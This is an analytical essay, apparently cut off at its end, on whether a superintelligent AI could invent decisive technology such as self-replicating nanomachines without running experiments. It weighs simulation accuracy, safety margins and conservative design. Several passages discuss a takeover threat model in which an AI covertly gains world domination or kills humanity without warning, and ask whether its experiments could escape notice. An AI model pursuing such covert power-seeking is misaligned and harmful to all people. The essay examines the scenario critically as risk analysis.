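# Would technology designed only within reliably predictable physics give a superintelligent AI a decisive advantage?

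## What the argument says and the debate it belongs to

A superintelligent AI is a hypothetical system that far outperforms the best human minds at nearly every intellectual task, including scientific research and engineering. People who study its risks have long asked how it could turn intellectual ability into physical power. One answer is that it could invent technology far enough ahead of everyone else's to gain what the philosopher Nick Bostrom called a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to achieve complete world domination. Whether that answer is credible depends partly on how much engineering the AI could do by thought and calculation alone, because physical experiments take time and other people may notice them.

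The usual example is molecular nanotechnology, also called atomically precise manufacturing, which is proposed machinery that would build products by placing molecules with atomic precision. The engineer K. Eric Drexler popularized the idea in his 1986 book *Engines of Creation*, but nobody has built such machinery yet. "Atomically precise manufacturing" is a much narrower term than "nanotechnology". Open Philanthropy, a philanthropic funder that reviewed the field in 2015, counted carbon nanotubes, folded DNA structures and scanning tunnelling microscopes as nanotechnology but not as atomically precise manufacturing, since none of them allows the programmable manufacture of large objects. Much of the debate below is about this proposal, but the reasoning applies to any technology an AI might design before testing it.

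### Four moves

The debate takes place mostly in posts and comments on two online forums, LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum, and it tends to follow the same four steps.

The argument starts with the claim that a superintelligent AI could invent overwhelming technology quickly. In 2022, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and one of the best-known writers on AI risk, described what he regards as a lower bound on how such a system could win. It would use existing biotechnology to build microscopic self-replicating machines, and humanity would lose before it knew there was a conflict. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the institute's president, defend the physical side of this claim in *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, a page of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They point out that algae are already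 solar-powered, self-replicating factories about a micron wide. Algae are good evidence that physics permits such machines, but much weaker evidence that anyone could design a new kind without a long run of trials, since evolution had billions of years of them.

Critics answer that simulation is too inaccurate for one-shot design, in which a device should work the first time it is built, with little or no experimentation. leplen (2013), in *For FAI*, objected that writers on LessWrong glossed over the physics of nanotechnology in a way that "sets off every crackpot alarm I have". leplen, who was then finishing a physics doctorate on computer models of new materials, later made the objection more precise. Researchers can solve the equations for electrons exactly only for the smallest systems, so they use approximations, and they know which approximations are good only because experiments have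 tested them. An AI that wants nanotechnology to gain physical infrastructure is assumed to have no laboratory yet for such tests. The pseudonymous computational physicist titotal has since quantified the errors in these approximations and the computation they require, including for density functional theory (DFT), the standard approximate method for computing how electrons behave in molecules and materials.

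*Diamondoid bacteria nanobots* (titotal, 2023) recounts a case that illustrates the gap critics see between theory and practice at this scale. In the 2000s, a collaboration around the theorists Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle set out to build structures from diamond-like material, a few atoms at a time. They needed a tool tip that would place a pair of carbon atoms on a diamond surface and then release them. In one set of simulations, a germanium-based tip failed four times out of five. In a later paper, which used a more advanced simulation, it succeeded every time. No experiment settled whether it worked. The project's only experimental team, under Philip Moriarty at the University of Nottingham, spent ten months on diamond, got a few poorly resolved images of the surface, and moved to silicon. Without better images, nobody could have told whether the atoms were in place. The effort was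 small and underfunded, so it is weak evidence of what a far better designer could do.

Defenders reply that the critics have set the wrong test, because a designer can choose to build things whose behaviour it can predict and need not predict whatever nature presents. Drexler argues in *Radical Abundance* (2013) that engineers need to model only some systems, provided that some of those systems are also useful, and that their models may be wrong so long as the design's tolerances cover the known errors. This approach, called conservative design, means choosing a design for its predictability and giving it margins larger than the model's known errors, while sacrificing some performance. The safety margin is the factor by which a design's predicted capacity exceeds what it needs. A hook that has to hold one tonne and is calculated to hold three has a safety margin of three. Drexler's earlier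 *Nanosystems* applies the approach to molecular machinery. He calls this kind of work exploratory engineering, which uses known physics to show what technology that cannot yet be built could do, without claiming to know how or when anyone will build it.

Sceptics answer that a designer who stays within predictable physics gives up the advantage, because human engineers already do the same for the same reason. For molecular machines, they add, the designs that would beat biology or ordinary materials depend on weak attractions between neighbouring surfaces, which the simplest forms of DFT leave out. They also argue that predictability depends on earlier measurement. An experienced engineer can reasonably expect a new circuit board to work at the first attempt because manufacturers have already measured every chip on it. There is no comparable catalogue of tested parts for molecular machinery,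 so somebody would have to compile one.

### The argument in numbered form

The sceptical case depends on a distinction between reliably modelable and imprecise regimes. A reliably modelable regime is a range of materials, scales and conditions in which available models predict a design's behaviour well enough to build it without prior trials. For example, an engineer choosing a steel beam for an ordinary building looks up the strength of the steel, calculates the load, adds a margin and orders the beam. An imprecise regime is a range in which model error, missing data or the amount of computation required leaves the outcome uncertain until someone tries it. For example, chemists can estimate how active an untried industrial catalyst will be, but they will not build a plant around it until they have run the reaction.

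With those terms, the argument goes as follows.

1. Without experiments, an agent can rely only on designs in reliably modelable regimes.
2. Humans already exploit those regimes.
3. What remains to be gained there is too little to be decisive.
4. Decisive technology therefore lies in imprecise regimes, where the experiments needed are slow and visible.

The conclusion is that we should not expect any invention to be rapid, hidden and decisive all at once.

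The numbered argument is reconstructed from more than a decade of forum exchanges, in which people usually defended one step at a time. No canonical text sets it out in this form, and any given sceptic might want to soften one of the premises.

The conclusion is narrow. It is compatible with decisive technology that arrives slowly or after a research programme everyone can see, and with quick inventions that are merely useful. It also concerns only invention, so an AI that gained power through persuasion, money or existing weapons would not be a counterexample.

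Premise 4 has two parts. The first, that any decisive technology lies in imprecise regimes, follows from premises 2 and 3. The second, that experiments in those regimes are slow and visible, is a further factual claim about laboratories and who is watching them. The argument therefore depends on four separate claims. If a reader gives each an 80% chance of being true and treats them as independent, the chance that all four are true is only about 41%. The conclusion is at least that likely, because it could also be true for another reason, such as molecular nanotechnology turning out to be unworkable for anyone.

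Premises 1 and 2 may also cover different ranges of physics, depending on whose models count as "available". A superintelligent AI may have better models than human engineers have. If so, it can design without trials across a wider range of physics than humans have already worked in. To close this gap between the premises, a sceptic has to argue that better models would not widen the range much, or that widening it takes new experimental data rather than more thought.

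### Which premise each reply attacks

Yudkowsky and Soares dispute premise 1 in *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, part of If Anyone Builds It. They argue that a good enough reasoner will often find that existing observations already contain the answer a new test would have given. Failing that, it can take its ten best guesses about how the world works and build a device that functions whichever of them is right. They cite the GPS satellites, which carried one clock program that used Einstein's theory and another that did not. The example shows that engineers can build despite uncertainty, but it was an easy case because there were two possibilities and the engineers could name both. A device that covers ten guesses still fails if all ten share a false assumption. Engineers call this kind of mistake, which makes many apparently independent designs fail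 together, a common-cause error.

People disagree about how much the problems with present-day simulation support premise 1. A commenter beneath *Diamondoid bacteria nanobots* objected that nobody expects existing software to suffice, so its error rates and running times are little evidence of what a superintelligence could do. On this view, a physical limit would still apply to a superintelligence, for example if someone showed that the necessary bonds take more energy to form than a device of that size could store. The objection seems partly right, because slow software is a weak reason to think that a problem will stay hard. But it offers no positive evidence that a shortcut exists, and titotal similarly points out that a technology "not proven to be impossible" is not therefore inevitable.

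Drexler's work bears mainly on premise 2. If known physics already permits machines that nobody has built, then humans may understand how a regime behaves without having fully exploited it. Premise 3 can fail in two ways even if premise 2 is broadly true. An AI could find new arrangements of well-understood parts, as the inventors of many past machines did. Or it could invent nothing and use existing technology faster, in greater numbers and with better coordination than any human organisation manages. The important quantity in this second case is the doubling time, which is how long a growing stock, such as factories or robots, takes to become twice as large. A stock that doubles every year is about a thousand times larger after ten years. With a doubling time of one month, the same growth takes ten months. Such a build-up need not involve any component that is hard to predict, so the sceptic's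 points about simulation do not apply to it.

The reply to premise 4 concerns the pace of experiments. Yudkowsky and Soares concede that even very fast thinkers must sometimes wait for results, but they expect such thinkers to find quicker tests, run many in parallel, or combine several in one experiment and separate the data afterwards. They point to the Human Genome Project, which finished two years ahead of a fifteen-year schedule and $300 million under a $3 billion budget, with most of the mapping done in the last two years by improved methods. That late acceleration supports their view, but the whole project still took thirteen years and cost only a tenth less than planned. titotal stresses that parts of research do not speed up with faster thinking. A program learning the board game Go can play a hundred thousand games a minute, whereas someone in a laboratory has to order parts, prepare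 samples and work out what went wrong last time. titotal also thinks that people would have a very good chance of detecting such an attempt if they looked.

### Who holds what

titotal and leplen are the clearest voices on the sceptical side, though neither holds that molecular nanotechnology is impossible. leplen began the 2013 exchange by disclaiming any strong opinion on the matter. titotal guesses that it is at least sixty years away, if it comes at all, but that estimate assumes the 2023 rate of research. On what a superintelligent system could do, titotal is openly more tentative, and expects research to go faster, though by less than many enthusiasts suppose.

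On the other side, Yudkowsky and Soares hold the strong position that the need for experiments would not much hinder a superintelligence. Drexler is only partly on their side, because his case is about what physics allows and how engineers can reason about it. Exploratory engineering, by definition, does not cover how quickly a system could be built. Someone can accept everything in *Nanosystems* and still think the first working system would take decades.

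People also disagree about how much this debate matters to the case for AI risk. In the comments on *Diamondoid bacteria nanobots*, one participant noted that Yudkowsky often denies that his case depends on nanotechnology. Another replied that one version does depend on it, the one in which an AI kills everyone without warning. That AI would then have to make its own computer hardware without human supply chains, and self-replicating factories are the proposed way to do that. The second commenter seems right about that version. The numbered argument, if it succeeds, counts much more against a sudden, unannounced defeat than against AI risk in general.

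### Two claims to keep apart from it

The argument does not rely on doubts about whether AI will ever become superintelligent, and it is interesting only if we set them aside, since nobody needs a special reason to think that a mediocre AI will not invent decisive technology. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* similarly separates how capable AIs become from what they could build. The paper says that AIs would quite plausibly leave human experts far behind soon after AI research became fully automated. Whether enough such AIs could build science-fiction technologies within a couple of years, it says, depends a good deal on how hard each technology is to develop, since a nuclear weapon, for example, is probably harder to develop than an axe.

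The sceptics also do not claim that a decisive invention would require undiscovered physics. leplen thinks the known laws are essentially right for this purpose, and titotal agrees that an AI could look them up. The untried catalyst obeys equations that physicists wrote down in the 1920s. Chemists lack the computing power to solve those equations accurately for a real surface and often do not know which impurities and defects it contains, and a better theory of fundamental physics would not solve either problem.

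## When a prediction is accurate enough to build on

According to premise 1, an agent that cannot run experiments can rely only on designs whose physics it can model reliably. How reliable a prediction has to be depends on what somebody wants to build. For example, a material's band gap, the range of energies that no electron in it can have, affects whether it conducts electricity and what colour of light it gives off in an LED. Diamond's gap is about 5.5 electronvolts (eV). An engineer who wants diamond as an insulator can tolerate an error of 0.3 eV, because a gap of 5.2 eV would insulate just as well at room temperature. The same error would be too large for a green LED, which needs a gap of about 2.3 eV, because a material with a gap of 2.0 eV would glow orange-red.

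A prediction is accurate enough when its error is smaller than the error the design can tolerate. Predictions can fail this test for four main reasons. The equations may be approximate, the computation may take too long, the designer may lack some fact about the particular object, such as how pure it is, or the system may be chaotic, so that tiny differences at the start grow until the forecast is too inaccurate to use. Hard thinking helps with some of these problems much more than with others. An AI could find a better approximation or a faster algorithm without a laboratory, but it could not deduce the impurities in an unmeasured block of silicon.

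### The band-gap example

In 2023 titotal asked how long it would take to calculate the band gap of an arbitrary, previously unseen crystal to within 1%, given its atoms and their positions.

Physicists know the exact equation for this, the Schrödinger equation, but every electron repels every other, so nobody can solve for them one at a time. The full solution, called the wavefunction, assigns a number to every possible joint arrangement of all the electrons. On a grid with K points along each of three directions, a system of N electrons needs about K^(3N) numbers. Table salt has 28 electrons in its smallest formula unit, so even ten points in each direction would require 10^84 numbers, more than there are atoms in the observable universe. Titanium dioxide, with 76 electrons in its repeating unit, would require 10^228. Nobody can write down a solution that large, but it may still be possible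 to find the band gap another way, since that doesn't require all of those numbers.

The most popular alternative is DFT, which replaces the wavefunction with the density of electrons at each point. On the same coarse grid, that takes 1,000 numbers however many electrons there are. Nobody knows the exact formula for part of the electrons' effect on one another, so physicists approximate it. The simplest approximation treats the electrons around each point as if they belonged to a uniform gas of the same density. It is fast but typically gives only about half the true band gap. A method called GW, which takes more computation, starts from a DFT result and corrects each electron's energy for the way the surrounding electrons move and partly screen its charge.

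The computing time for the simple method usually grows as the cube of the number of electrons, while for conventional GW it grows as the fourth power. To illustrate the difference, titotal assumed that the simple method takes one minute for 100 electrons on a 128-core machine and ignored any other difference in speed.

| Electrons | Simple DFT (N³) | GW (N⁴) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 minute | 100 minutes |
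| 1,000 | 16 hours | 2 years |
| 10,000 | 2 years | 19,000 years |

Computer scientists would class both methods as efficient, because the computation they require doesn't grow exponentially. As the last row shows, a method can be efficient in this sense and still require too much computation to be practical.

Even a careful version of GW missed the 1% target in the results titotal used, with errors of 8% for diamond, 7% for calcium oxide and 11% for zinc oxide. titotal's question was a trick question, because no known method could guarantee accuracy within 1% for every material in a practical amount of time.

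Other methods are more accurate for small molecules, but the computation they need grows even faster with the size of the molecule. Chemists usually use a form of coupled-cluster theory as their standard of accuracy. With conventional implementations, the computation grows as the seventh power of the system's size, so doubling the size of a molecule multiplies the work by 128.

### Cost has fallen faster than error

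The 19,000-year figure was a poor guide to what physicists could do, even when titotal wrote. They had already avoided the fourth-power scaling by using random sampling. Instead of summing over every state an electron could occupy, the program averages over random mixtures of those states, and the number of mixtures it needs does not grow with the size of the system. *StochasticGW-GPU* (Thomas, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier calculation of this kind, on diamond and silicon samples with up to 10,976 electrons, that took under 2,000 core-hours, or about sixteen hours on titotal's 128-core machine. The paper's own version handles a silicon cluster with 35,144 electrons in minutes on about 1,000 graphics processors, and the computation required grows only slightly faster than the number of electrons. Machine-learned substitutes for GW need even less computation.

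These large calculations find one energy level at a time, and they use a one-pass version of GW that inherits some of the faults of the DFT result it starts from. The most accurate versions still take a lot of computing time. *Many-body perturbation theory vs. density functional theory* (Großmann, Thieme and colleagues, 2025) compared four versions of GW with measured band gaps, and had to limit the three most demanding to crystals with six or fewer atoms in the repeating unit. Even so, the comparison took several million processor-hours. But researchers cut a calculation from millennia to hours without any new physics, which is a strong reason not to treat a current running time as a limit on a superintelligence.

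The best version that Großmann and colleagues tested had an average error of about 0.3 eV across roughly a hundred materials. The two leading forms of DFT were off by about 0.6 and 0.8 eV on the materials that every method could handle. That is progress, but an error of 0.3 eV is still the difference between a green LED and an orange one.

Some of the remaining error has a known cause. The figures titotal quoted come from *Quasiparticle Self-Consistent GW Theory* (van Schilfgaarde, Kotani and Faleev, 2006), which notes that its calculations leave out the small vibrations that atoms make even at absolute zero. These vibrations narrow the gap, by an estimated 0.3 eV or so in diamond. *mlGW* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) uses a more recent measured value of 0.41 eV as its reference, which is 7.5% of diamond's gap. So nearly all of the 8% error came from an effect the physicists knew they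 had omitted. They also knew which way it would push the answer, so a designer can allow for an error like this.

Adding the missing physics one piece at a time does not always bring the answer closer to the measured value. The best method in the 2025 comparison gives diamond a gap of 5.64 eV, very close to the measured 5.5 eV, but it leaves out the vibrations. Subtracting 0.4 eV for them lowers the result to about 5.2 eV, which is 5% too low, so the good agreement depends on two errors that happen to cancel. In copper chloride, where vibrations matter little, the errors do not cancel. The best method gives 2.84 eV against a measured 3.4 eV, while a simpler version gives 3.64 eV and is closer. This is a serious problem for someone who cannot run experiments, because a method can pass its tests on familiar materials for a reason that does not apply to a new one.

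On the other hand, calculation is sometimes more accurate than measurement. One experiment on beryllium selenide gave a band gap of 5.5 eV, while Großmann and colleagues calculated 3.98 eV. They concluded that the experiment had measured a different, larger energy difference in the material, and an X-ray study after that experiment had found a true gap of 3.8 eV. They also found several other mismatches between calculation and experiment that probably came from poor samples or misread data, and they judge their best method to be arguably within experimental tolerance for most materials. An AI limited to the published literature would have to work out which results to trust, and these cases are some evidence that it could do this partly by calculation.

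### Missing facts and chaos

All of this concerns ideal crystals. To predict the band gap of an actual block of silicon, one has to know whether it is crystalline or glassy, how hot it is and what impurities it contains. Replacing one silicon atom in a million with phosphorus raises the number of electrons free to carry current at room temperature by a factor of several million. For copper sulphide, missing facts made the band-gap calculation itself fail. Großmann and colleagues calculated that a perfect crystal has no gap, but measurements give 1.1 to 1.2 eV. Real samples are disordered and missing some atoms, and earlier work suggests that small displacements of the atoms are enough to open a gap.

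titotal also gives an everyday example. Suppose an AI has to guess a password from a week of chat with its owner, and learns that it is the name of the owner's first cat. A stranger named the cat twenty years ago. The conversation contains almost no information about the answer, so a better reasoner has nothing to reason from.

A designer can deal with missing facts about a material in two ways without measuring each object. One is to make the material so carefully that its composition is known, as the chip industry does, though someone must then check that the process works. The other is to choose a design that works for every likely composition.

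Chaos sets a different kind of limit. In a chaotic system, small errors grow exponentially, so better measurement extends a forecast surprisingly little. If errors double every day, measuring the starting conditions a thousand times more precisely adds only about ten days. Many systems may also take a lot of computation to predict. Stephen Wolfram argues in *Can AI Solve Science?* that some are computationally irreducible, which means that neither humans nor AIs can find out what they will do much faster than by working through every step. In *What If We Had Bigger Brains?*, however, he holds that such systems always contain "pockets of computational reducibility", features that someone can predict without following every detail. For example, a student can calculate the pressure of a gas without tracking its molecules.

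Chaos seems the least troublesome of the four problems for most engineering. A bridge at rest is not chaotic. When designers deal with chaos, such as turbulent air around a wing, they usually need only an average force and can ignore the path of each eddy. Chaos matters much more to a plan that depends on exactly how the weather or a crowd will behave weeks later.

### What a safety margin buys

A design can tolerate a lot of error if its margins are large enough, and a simple model shows how much. Suppose that a part's true strength equals its predicted strength multiplied by a lognormal error, meaning a factor whose logarithm follows a bell curve centred on zero with standard deviation s. With s = 0.3, about two thirds of parts are between 26% weaker and 35% stronger than predicted.

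Now give each part a safety margin of k. It fails if the unknown factor is below 1/k, and the probability of that is

P(failure) = Φ(−ln k / s),

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard bell-curve variable falls below x. The table applies this to a machine that needs all of its 1,000 parts to work, assuming that the parts' errors are independent and s = 0.3.

| Safety margin k | One part fails | The machine fails |
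|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1% | almost certainly |
| 3 | 0.013% | 12% |
| 4 | 0.0002% | 0.2% |

With a margin of 2, the builder should expect about ten broken parts, and the chance that none breaks is roughly 1 in 36,000. Doubling the margin to 4 makes it nearly certain that no part breaks. In a structure this is often a modest change, such as using bars with four times the cross-section that the load requires instead of twice. This is the best case for conservative design. A model with typical errors of around 30% would fail titotal's 1% test badly, but an engineer could still use it to build a thousand-part machine that works the first time.

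The calculation is very sensitive to the spread, s, though. If the true spread is 0.4 and the designer believes it is 0.3, the machine with a margin of 4 fails about 23% of the time instead of 0.2%. Designers normally learn the spread by comparing past predictions with measurements. For a new kind of part there may be no such comparisons, and then the designer has to guess the spread to set the margin.

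Assuming that parts fail independently is also generous, although dropping the assumption has mixed effects. If one wrong constant makes every part weak by the same factor, the machine with a margin of 2 fails only 1% of the time, because either all the parts fail or none do. But spare parts are then useless, since they are equally weak. The model also covers only the kind of failure the designer anticipated. A bar with four times the necessary strength can still corrode, and a strong gear can still jam.

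### Why chemistry needs much larger margins

The same arithmetic is much less favorable for chemical reactions. Molecules must get over an energy barrier to react, and the reaction rate is roughly proportional to e^(−E/RT), where E is the height of the barrier, T is the temperature and R is a constant. At room temperature RT is only about 0.6 kilocalories per mole (kcal/mol), so an error of 1 kcal/mol in the barrier changes the predicted rate about fivefold, and an error of 3 kcal/mol changes it about 150-fold. Breaking an ordinary bond between two carbon atoms takes roughly 83 kcal/mol, so an error of about 1% of a bond's energy is enough to make the predicted rate wrong by a factor of five. Chemists call an error of 1 kcal/mol or less "chemical accuracy", and it is hard to achieve with most methods.

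In the margin formula, s for a reaction rate is the typical energy error divided by RT. An energy error of 1 kcal/mol gives s of about 1.7. At that error, a process with 1,000 steps would need a rate margin of about 2,400 at each step to have the same 99.8% chance of working as the machine with a margin of 4. With an energy error of 3 kcal/mol, the margin at each step would have to exceed ten billion.

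A builder usually cannot get such a margin by waiting longer, because unwanted reactions continue in the meantime. The intended reaction has to be much faster than its competitors, so the designer has to find reactions where the difference in barriers is large. This requirement looks less daunting when expressed as an energy, since a rate margin of 2,400 corresponds to a barrier difference of a little under 5 kcal/mol, and a margin of ten billion to about 14 kcal/mol. Some reactions have differences that large, but a long process needs one at every step, which is harder to arrange than ordering thicker bars for a frame.

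### Hard in general, easy in particular

One objection to this line of argument is that it confuses hard problems with hard cases. titotal argued that if a single step of an AI's plan is "incomputable", the whole plan is. *10 quick takes about AGI*, a LessWrong post that quotes this claim, objects that results in computational complexity theory are mostly about methods that must solve every case of a problem. Proving that a problem is NP-hard shows that no method can solve all its cases in a time that grows only polynomially with their size, unless a widely believed conjecture is false. A particular case may still have some regularity that makes it easy, an approximate answer may be good enough, or the planner may find a way to avoid the problem. A commenter pointed out that in the password example, an AI would do better to look for a bug in the lock. Gwern makes a related argument in *Complexity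 no Bar to AI*, that people who appeal to complexity overlook extra resources, constant factors and the large rewards that a small advantage in intelligence can bring.

The objection is correct about complexity theory, and it exposes a weakness in the band-gap test. titotal asked for 1% accuracy on any given material, but a designer who needs a semiconductor can choose silicon and look up its gap.

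It weakens the rest of titotal's case less, because titotal used "incomputable" loosely, to mean that nobody could carry out the step within the first few tries with little or no experimentation. A step can be incomputable in this sense because a necessary constant is unmeasured or because the calculation needs more computing power than anyone has, even if no theorem forbids it. One critic of the *10 quick takes* post made this point in the comments, adding that errors compound when each uncertain estimate feeds the next.

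titotal's own reply was about who has to prove what. Some tasks are impossible, and anyone can defend any plan by answering each refutation with the thought that a cleverer agent would have found another way. titotal therefore wanted defenders to show that a workable plan exists. This seems fair as a reply to someone who is confident that an AI would succeed. It is weaker support for titotal's own confidence, which was above 99%, that at least one step of Yudkowsky's nanotechnology scenario could not be computed within practical limits. Failing to find an easy case is only modest evidence that there are none, especially when a much better searcher would be looking. The author of the post adds that someone guessing in advance might well have said that nobody could design a modern processor without hopeless amounts of trial and error. Humans did design one, though they had decades of measurements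 on earlier chips to work from.

### How far premise 1 holds

Read literally, premise 1 is nearly true by definition, since regimes that can be modeled reliably are the ones that need no trials. The main exception is an agent that does not need its design to work the first time. If failures do little harm and nobody notices them, it can build something with a one-in-ten chance of working and try again. titotal allows for this, noting that precise calculation matters less where mistakes carry little risk. But repeated attempts are effectively experiments, so this exception shifts the dispute to premise 4.

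Restricting designs to reliably predictable physics is a serious limit only if the reliable range is narrow, and that range varies greatly by application. It is wide for load-bearing structures made from well-measured materials, because a fourfold safety margin covers prediction errors that would be unacceptable in physics research. It is currently narrow for the long sequences of new chemical reactions that a builder of molecular machinery would need.

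That second boundary could move quickly, however, because the rate margin needed depends exponentially on the energy error. If an AI cut the typical error from 3 kcal/mol to 0.3, the margin needed at each of the 1,000 steps would fall from over ten billion to about ten. The sceptic has to argue that an AI without a laboratory could not reach that accuracy, or could not know that it had.

Knowing whether an approximation is accurate enough is probably the harder part, but for a small enough group of atoms, a slow and nearly exact calculation can check it without an experiment. When a commenter suggested something similar to leplen in 2013, leplen accepted that it would weaken the argument if the slow calculation were practical to run. This kind of check would work best for reactions that involve only a few atoms at a time, in surroundings the designer controls. It would not reveal a contaminated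 surface or a missing atom, so someone would still have to inspect a real device for such defects.

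## Designs chosen because they are easy to analyse

A designer who needs a semiconductor can choose silicon, and Drexler's case for conservative design extends that freedom to whole machines. Farnam Street's *The Difference Between Science And Engineering* excerpts his argument from *Radical Abundance*. A scientific theory has to hold for every system in its range, and one failed prediction can refute it. If physicists have five rival theories of the same thing, at least four are wrong. An engineer with five candidate designs needs just one that works, even if it works only in a narrow range of conditions.

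Drexler thinks this is why two experts can disagree about what the same body of knowledge allows. A scientist may see many open questions and assume that they rule out any engineering, while an engineer may find that the settled part is enough for the job. "In engineering, the fewer experiments, the better," he writes. Human engineers prefer fewer experiments because surprises are expensive, but an AI without a laboratory would have to do without experiments entirely.

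Exploratory engineering takes the preference further because exploratory engineers do not have to build anything. They can choose a design purely for ease of analysis and ignore whether anyone has the tools to make it. Drexler describes the field's subject matter as "the timeless implications of known physical law" in a passage quoted in Overcoming Bias' *My Critique Of Drexler*. One of his precedents is spaceflight. In an extract in Futurismic's *Predicting future technologies with Eric Drexler* (2009), he writes that people early in the twentieth century understood the physics of rockets well but lacked the metalworking and engineering skill to build large ones.

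### Stiff parts, vacuum and sliding rods

The fullest example is *Nanosystems* (1992), which grew out of Drexler's MIT doctoral thesis, *Molecular machinery and manufacturing with applications to computation* (1991). The thesis assembled methods for analysing machines with moving parts a few nanometres across, then applied those methods to computers and factories. Three of the book's choices show how the approach works.

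The first is to make everything out of stiff, diamond-like solids. Heat makes every part of a small machine jiggle, and if a tool tip jiggles by more than the distance between atoms, it will sometimes act on the wrong one. The typical displacement is

σ = √(k_B T / k),

where k_B is Boltzmann's constant, T is the temperature and k is the stiffness with which the machine holds the tip. At room temperature a stiffness of 10 newtons per metre gives about 0.02 nanometres, roughly an eighth of the length of a bond between two carbon atoms. A support a hundred times floppier would let the tip wander by 0.2 nanometres, which is more than a bond length. The stiff design also forgives bad modelling. If the true stiffness is only half what the designer calculated, the displacement rises by 41%, to about 0.03 nanometres, and the tip still points at the right atom.

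Drexler also put the machinery in a vacuum, so that he did not have to model a liquid or stray molecules that would collide and react with the parts. He designed computers whose switches are pairs of sliding rods, in which a knob on one rod either blocks the other or lets it pass. He expected molecular electronics to be faster, but how electrons behave in such small structures depends on details he could not calculate reliably, whereas he could estimate the forces on a rod.

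Even with these sacrifices, the calculated performance is very high. *A Technical Review Of Nanosystems* (Rintamaki, 2024) lists the book's main claims, which include computers that carry out 10^16 instructions per second per watt and factories that assemble a kilogram of products in under 10,000 seconds. The most important claim here is that such production systems could double their own stock in under 10,000 seconds, or a little less than three hours. Rintamaki, who was planning experiments in the field, thought the mathematics worked well enough to be interesting, though perhaps not at the speeds and strengths in the book.

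This is the main proposed counterexample to premise 3, the claim that too little remains in the regimes that can be modelled reliably to be decisive. It leaves a lot of room for error. If the true doubling time were a hundred times longer, or about twelve days, twenty doublings would still take less than eight months and multiply the stock a million times.

### An artificial red blood cell

The engineer Robert Freitas, one of the two theorists behind the diamond project of the 2000s, published a more specific design in a medical journal in 1998. *Species Respirocytes* (Freitas 2000) describes it as a mechanical red blood cell, a diamond-like sphere one micron across made of 18 billion precisely arranged atoms. It would store gas at 1,000 atmospheres, power its pumps with glucose from the blood, and carry a small computer and chemical sensors. Freitas calculated that it would deliver 236 times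 as much oxygen to the tissues as the same volume of natural red cells.

Freitas took about 100,000 atmospheres as a conservative working limit for flawless diamond or sapphire. He chose a pressure a hundred times lower because the danger from a rupture rises with pressure and the gas already packs densely at 1,000 atmospheres. Under the lognormal model in the last section, a hundredfold margin makes bursting very unlikely even if the designer's strength estimates are typically wrong by a factor of two or three. So a designer can give up 99% of a material's strength and still, on paper, beat biology by a factor of more than two hundred. This is good evidence that conservative design doesn't always eliminate the advantage.

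But bursting is the easiest failure to analyse. The margin does not help if the pumps jam, the sensors clog or the immune system attacks the sphere, and the 236-fold figure assumes that none of these happens. Better oxygen delivery would also not be a decisive advantage in Bostrom's sense. The cell is a counterexample to premise 3 because it shows that large gains may remain in well-understood physics, but it is the self-doubling factory that could make those gains decisive.

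### Knowing that a working design exists

Both designs contain many parts that nobody has built, and critics object that one hidden flaw could make either of them worthless. Freitas and Merkle (2004), in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, reply with an example of Drexler's. A machine needs five subsystems: a motor, a power supply, a vacuum pump, a pressure sensor and a gas-tight wall. The designer has ten options for each, and each option has an independent 50% chance of working. All ten options for one subsystem fail with probability 0.5^10, or about 0.001. The probability that every subsystem has at least one working option is therefore

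(1 − 0.5^10)^5 ≈ 0.995.

So it is nearly certain that some complete design works, although every individual option is as likely to fail as to succeed.

However, an AI that gets one attempt needs to know which design works. If it picks one option blindly for each subsystem, the whole machine works with probability 0.5^5, or about 3%. Around 3,000 of the 100,000 possible combinations should work, but the 99.5% figure doesn't help the AI find them.

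Testing would close the gap cheaply. If the designer can try each option separately, it takes about two tests on average to find a working motor, and about ten tests to find all five parts. Without tests, the designer has to become more confident by calculation. Choosing options that are each 90% likely to work gives a 59% chance for the machine, and 99% for each gives 95%. A superintelligence might well manage that for five parts. For a thousand different parts, 99% confidence in each gives a chance of about 0.004%. (A machine could also carry several versions of each part at once, an approach that a later section takes up.)

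The 99.5% figure also depends on the options failing independently. A common-cause error, such as a wrong assumption about friction in all ten pump designs, would make them fail together. The table shows how much this changes the figure. In every row, each option taken alone still has an even chance of working.

| How options fail | Some complete design works | A blindly chosen design works |
|---|---|---|
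| Independently | 99.5% | 3% |
| One assumption behind the whole machine has a 10% chance of being false | 90% | 5% |
| Each subsystem has its own assumption with a 10% chance of being false | 59% | 3% |
| All ten options for a subsystem work or fail together | 3% | 3% |

In the second and third rows, if an assumption is false, every option that relies on it fails. Adding more options barely helps in these rows because almost all of the remaining risk comes from the shared assumptions.

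Freitas and Merkle answer that the options are diverse. They argue that there are a vast number of possible robot arms and many chemical routes to stiff hydrocarbons, and that if all of those failed, there would still be the rest of the periodic table. This is a good answer to a flaw in one arm, but it is less convincing about assumptions that every version shares. The most important of these is that mechanosynthesis works, meaning that a machine can bring reactive molecules together at a chosen place and get the intended reaction. The best-known critic of molecular nanotechnology denied that it could.

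### Fat fingers and sticky fingers

Richard Smalley, who shared a Nobel Prize for discovering the carbon molecule buckminsterfullerene, made two objections to self-replicating mechanical nanobots in *Scientific American* in 2001. The "fat fingers" objection was that controlling a reaction means controlling all of the ten or so atoms around it, and there is no room for that many manipulators. The "sticky fingers" objection was that an atom would stick to the manipulator and not come off. Smalley concluded that such nanobots were "simply not possible in our world". Eleven months earlier, he had said that when scientists say something is impossible, "they're probably wrong", and Freitas and Merkle print the two statements side by side in an appendix to their book.

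Drexler replied that nobody had proposed a finger for every atom. A tool would hold one reactive group by an ordinary chemical bond, and the shape of the tool and the surface would constrain the rest. Smalley later argued that such control would require something like an enzyme, which could work only in water. Drexler called this a straw man too, and pointed to research on enzymes that work in organic solvents.

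Drexler seems to have had the stronger argument about fat fingers. Sticky fingers were a real difficulty, but one that depended on the tool and surface. titotal compares the task to laying bricks by gluing your hand to a brick, gluing the brick to the wall, and ripping your hand away. Whether the brick stays on the wall depends on which joint is weaker, and a designer has some control over that.

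### Placing atoms by 2026

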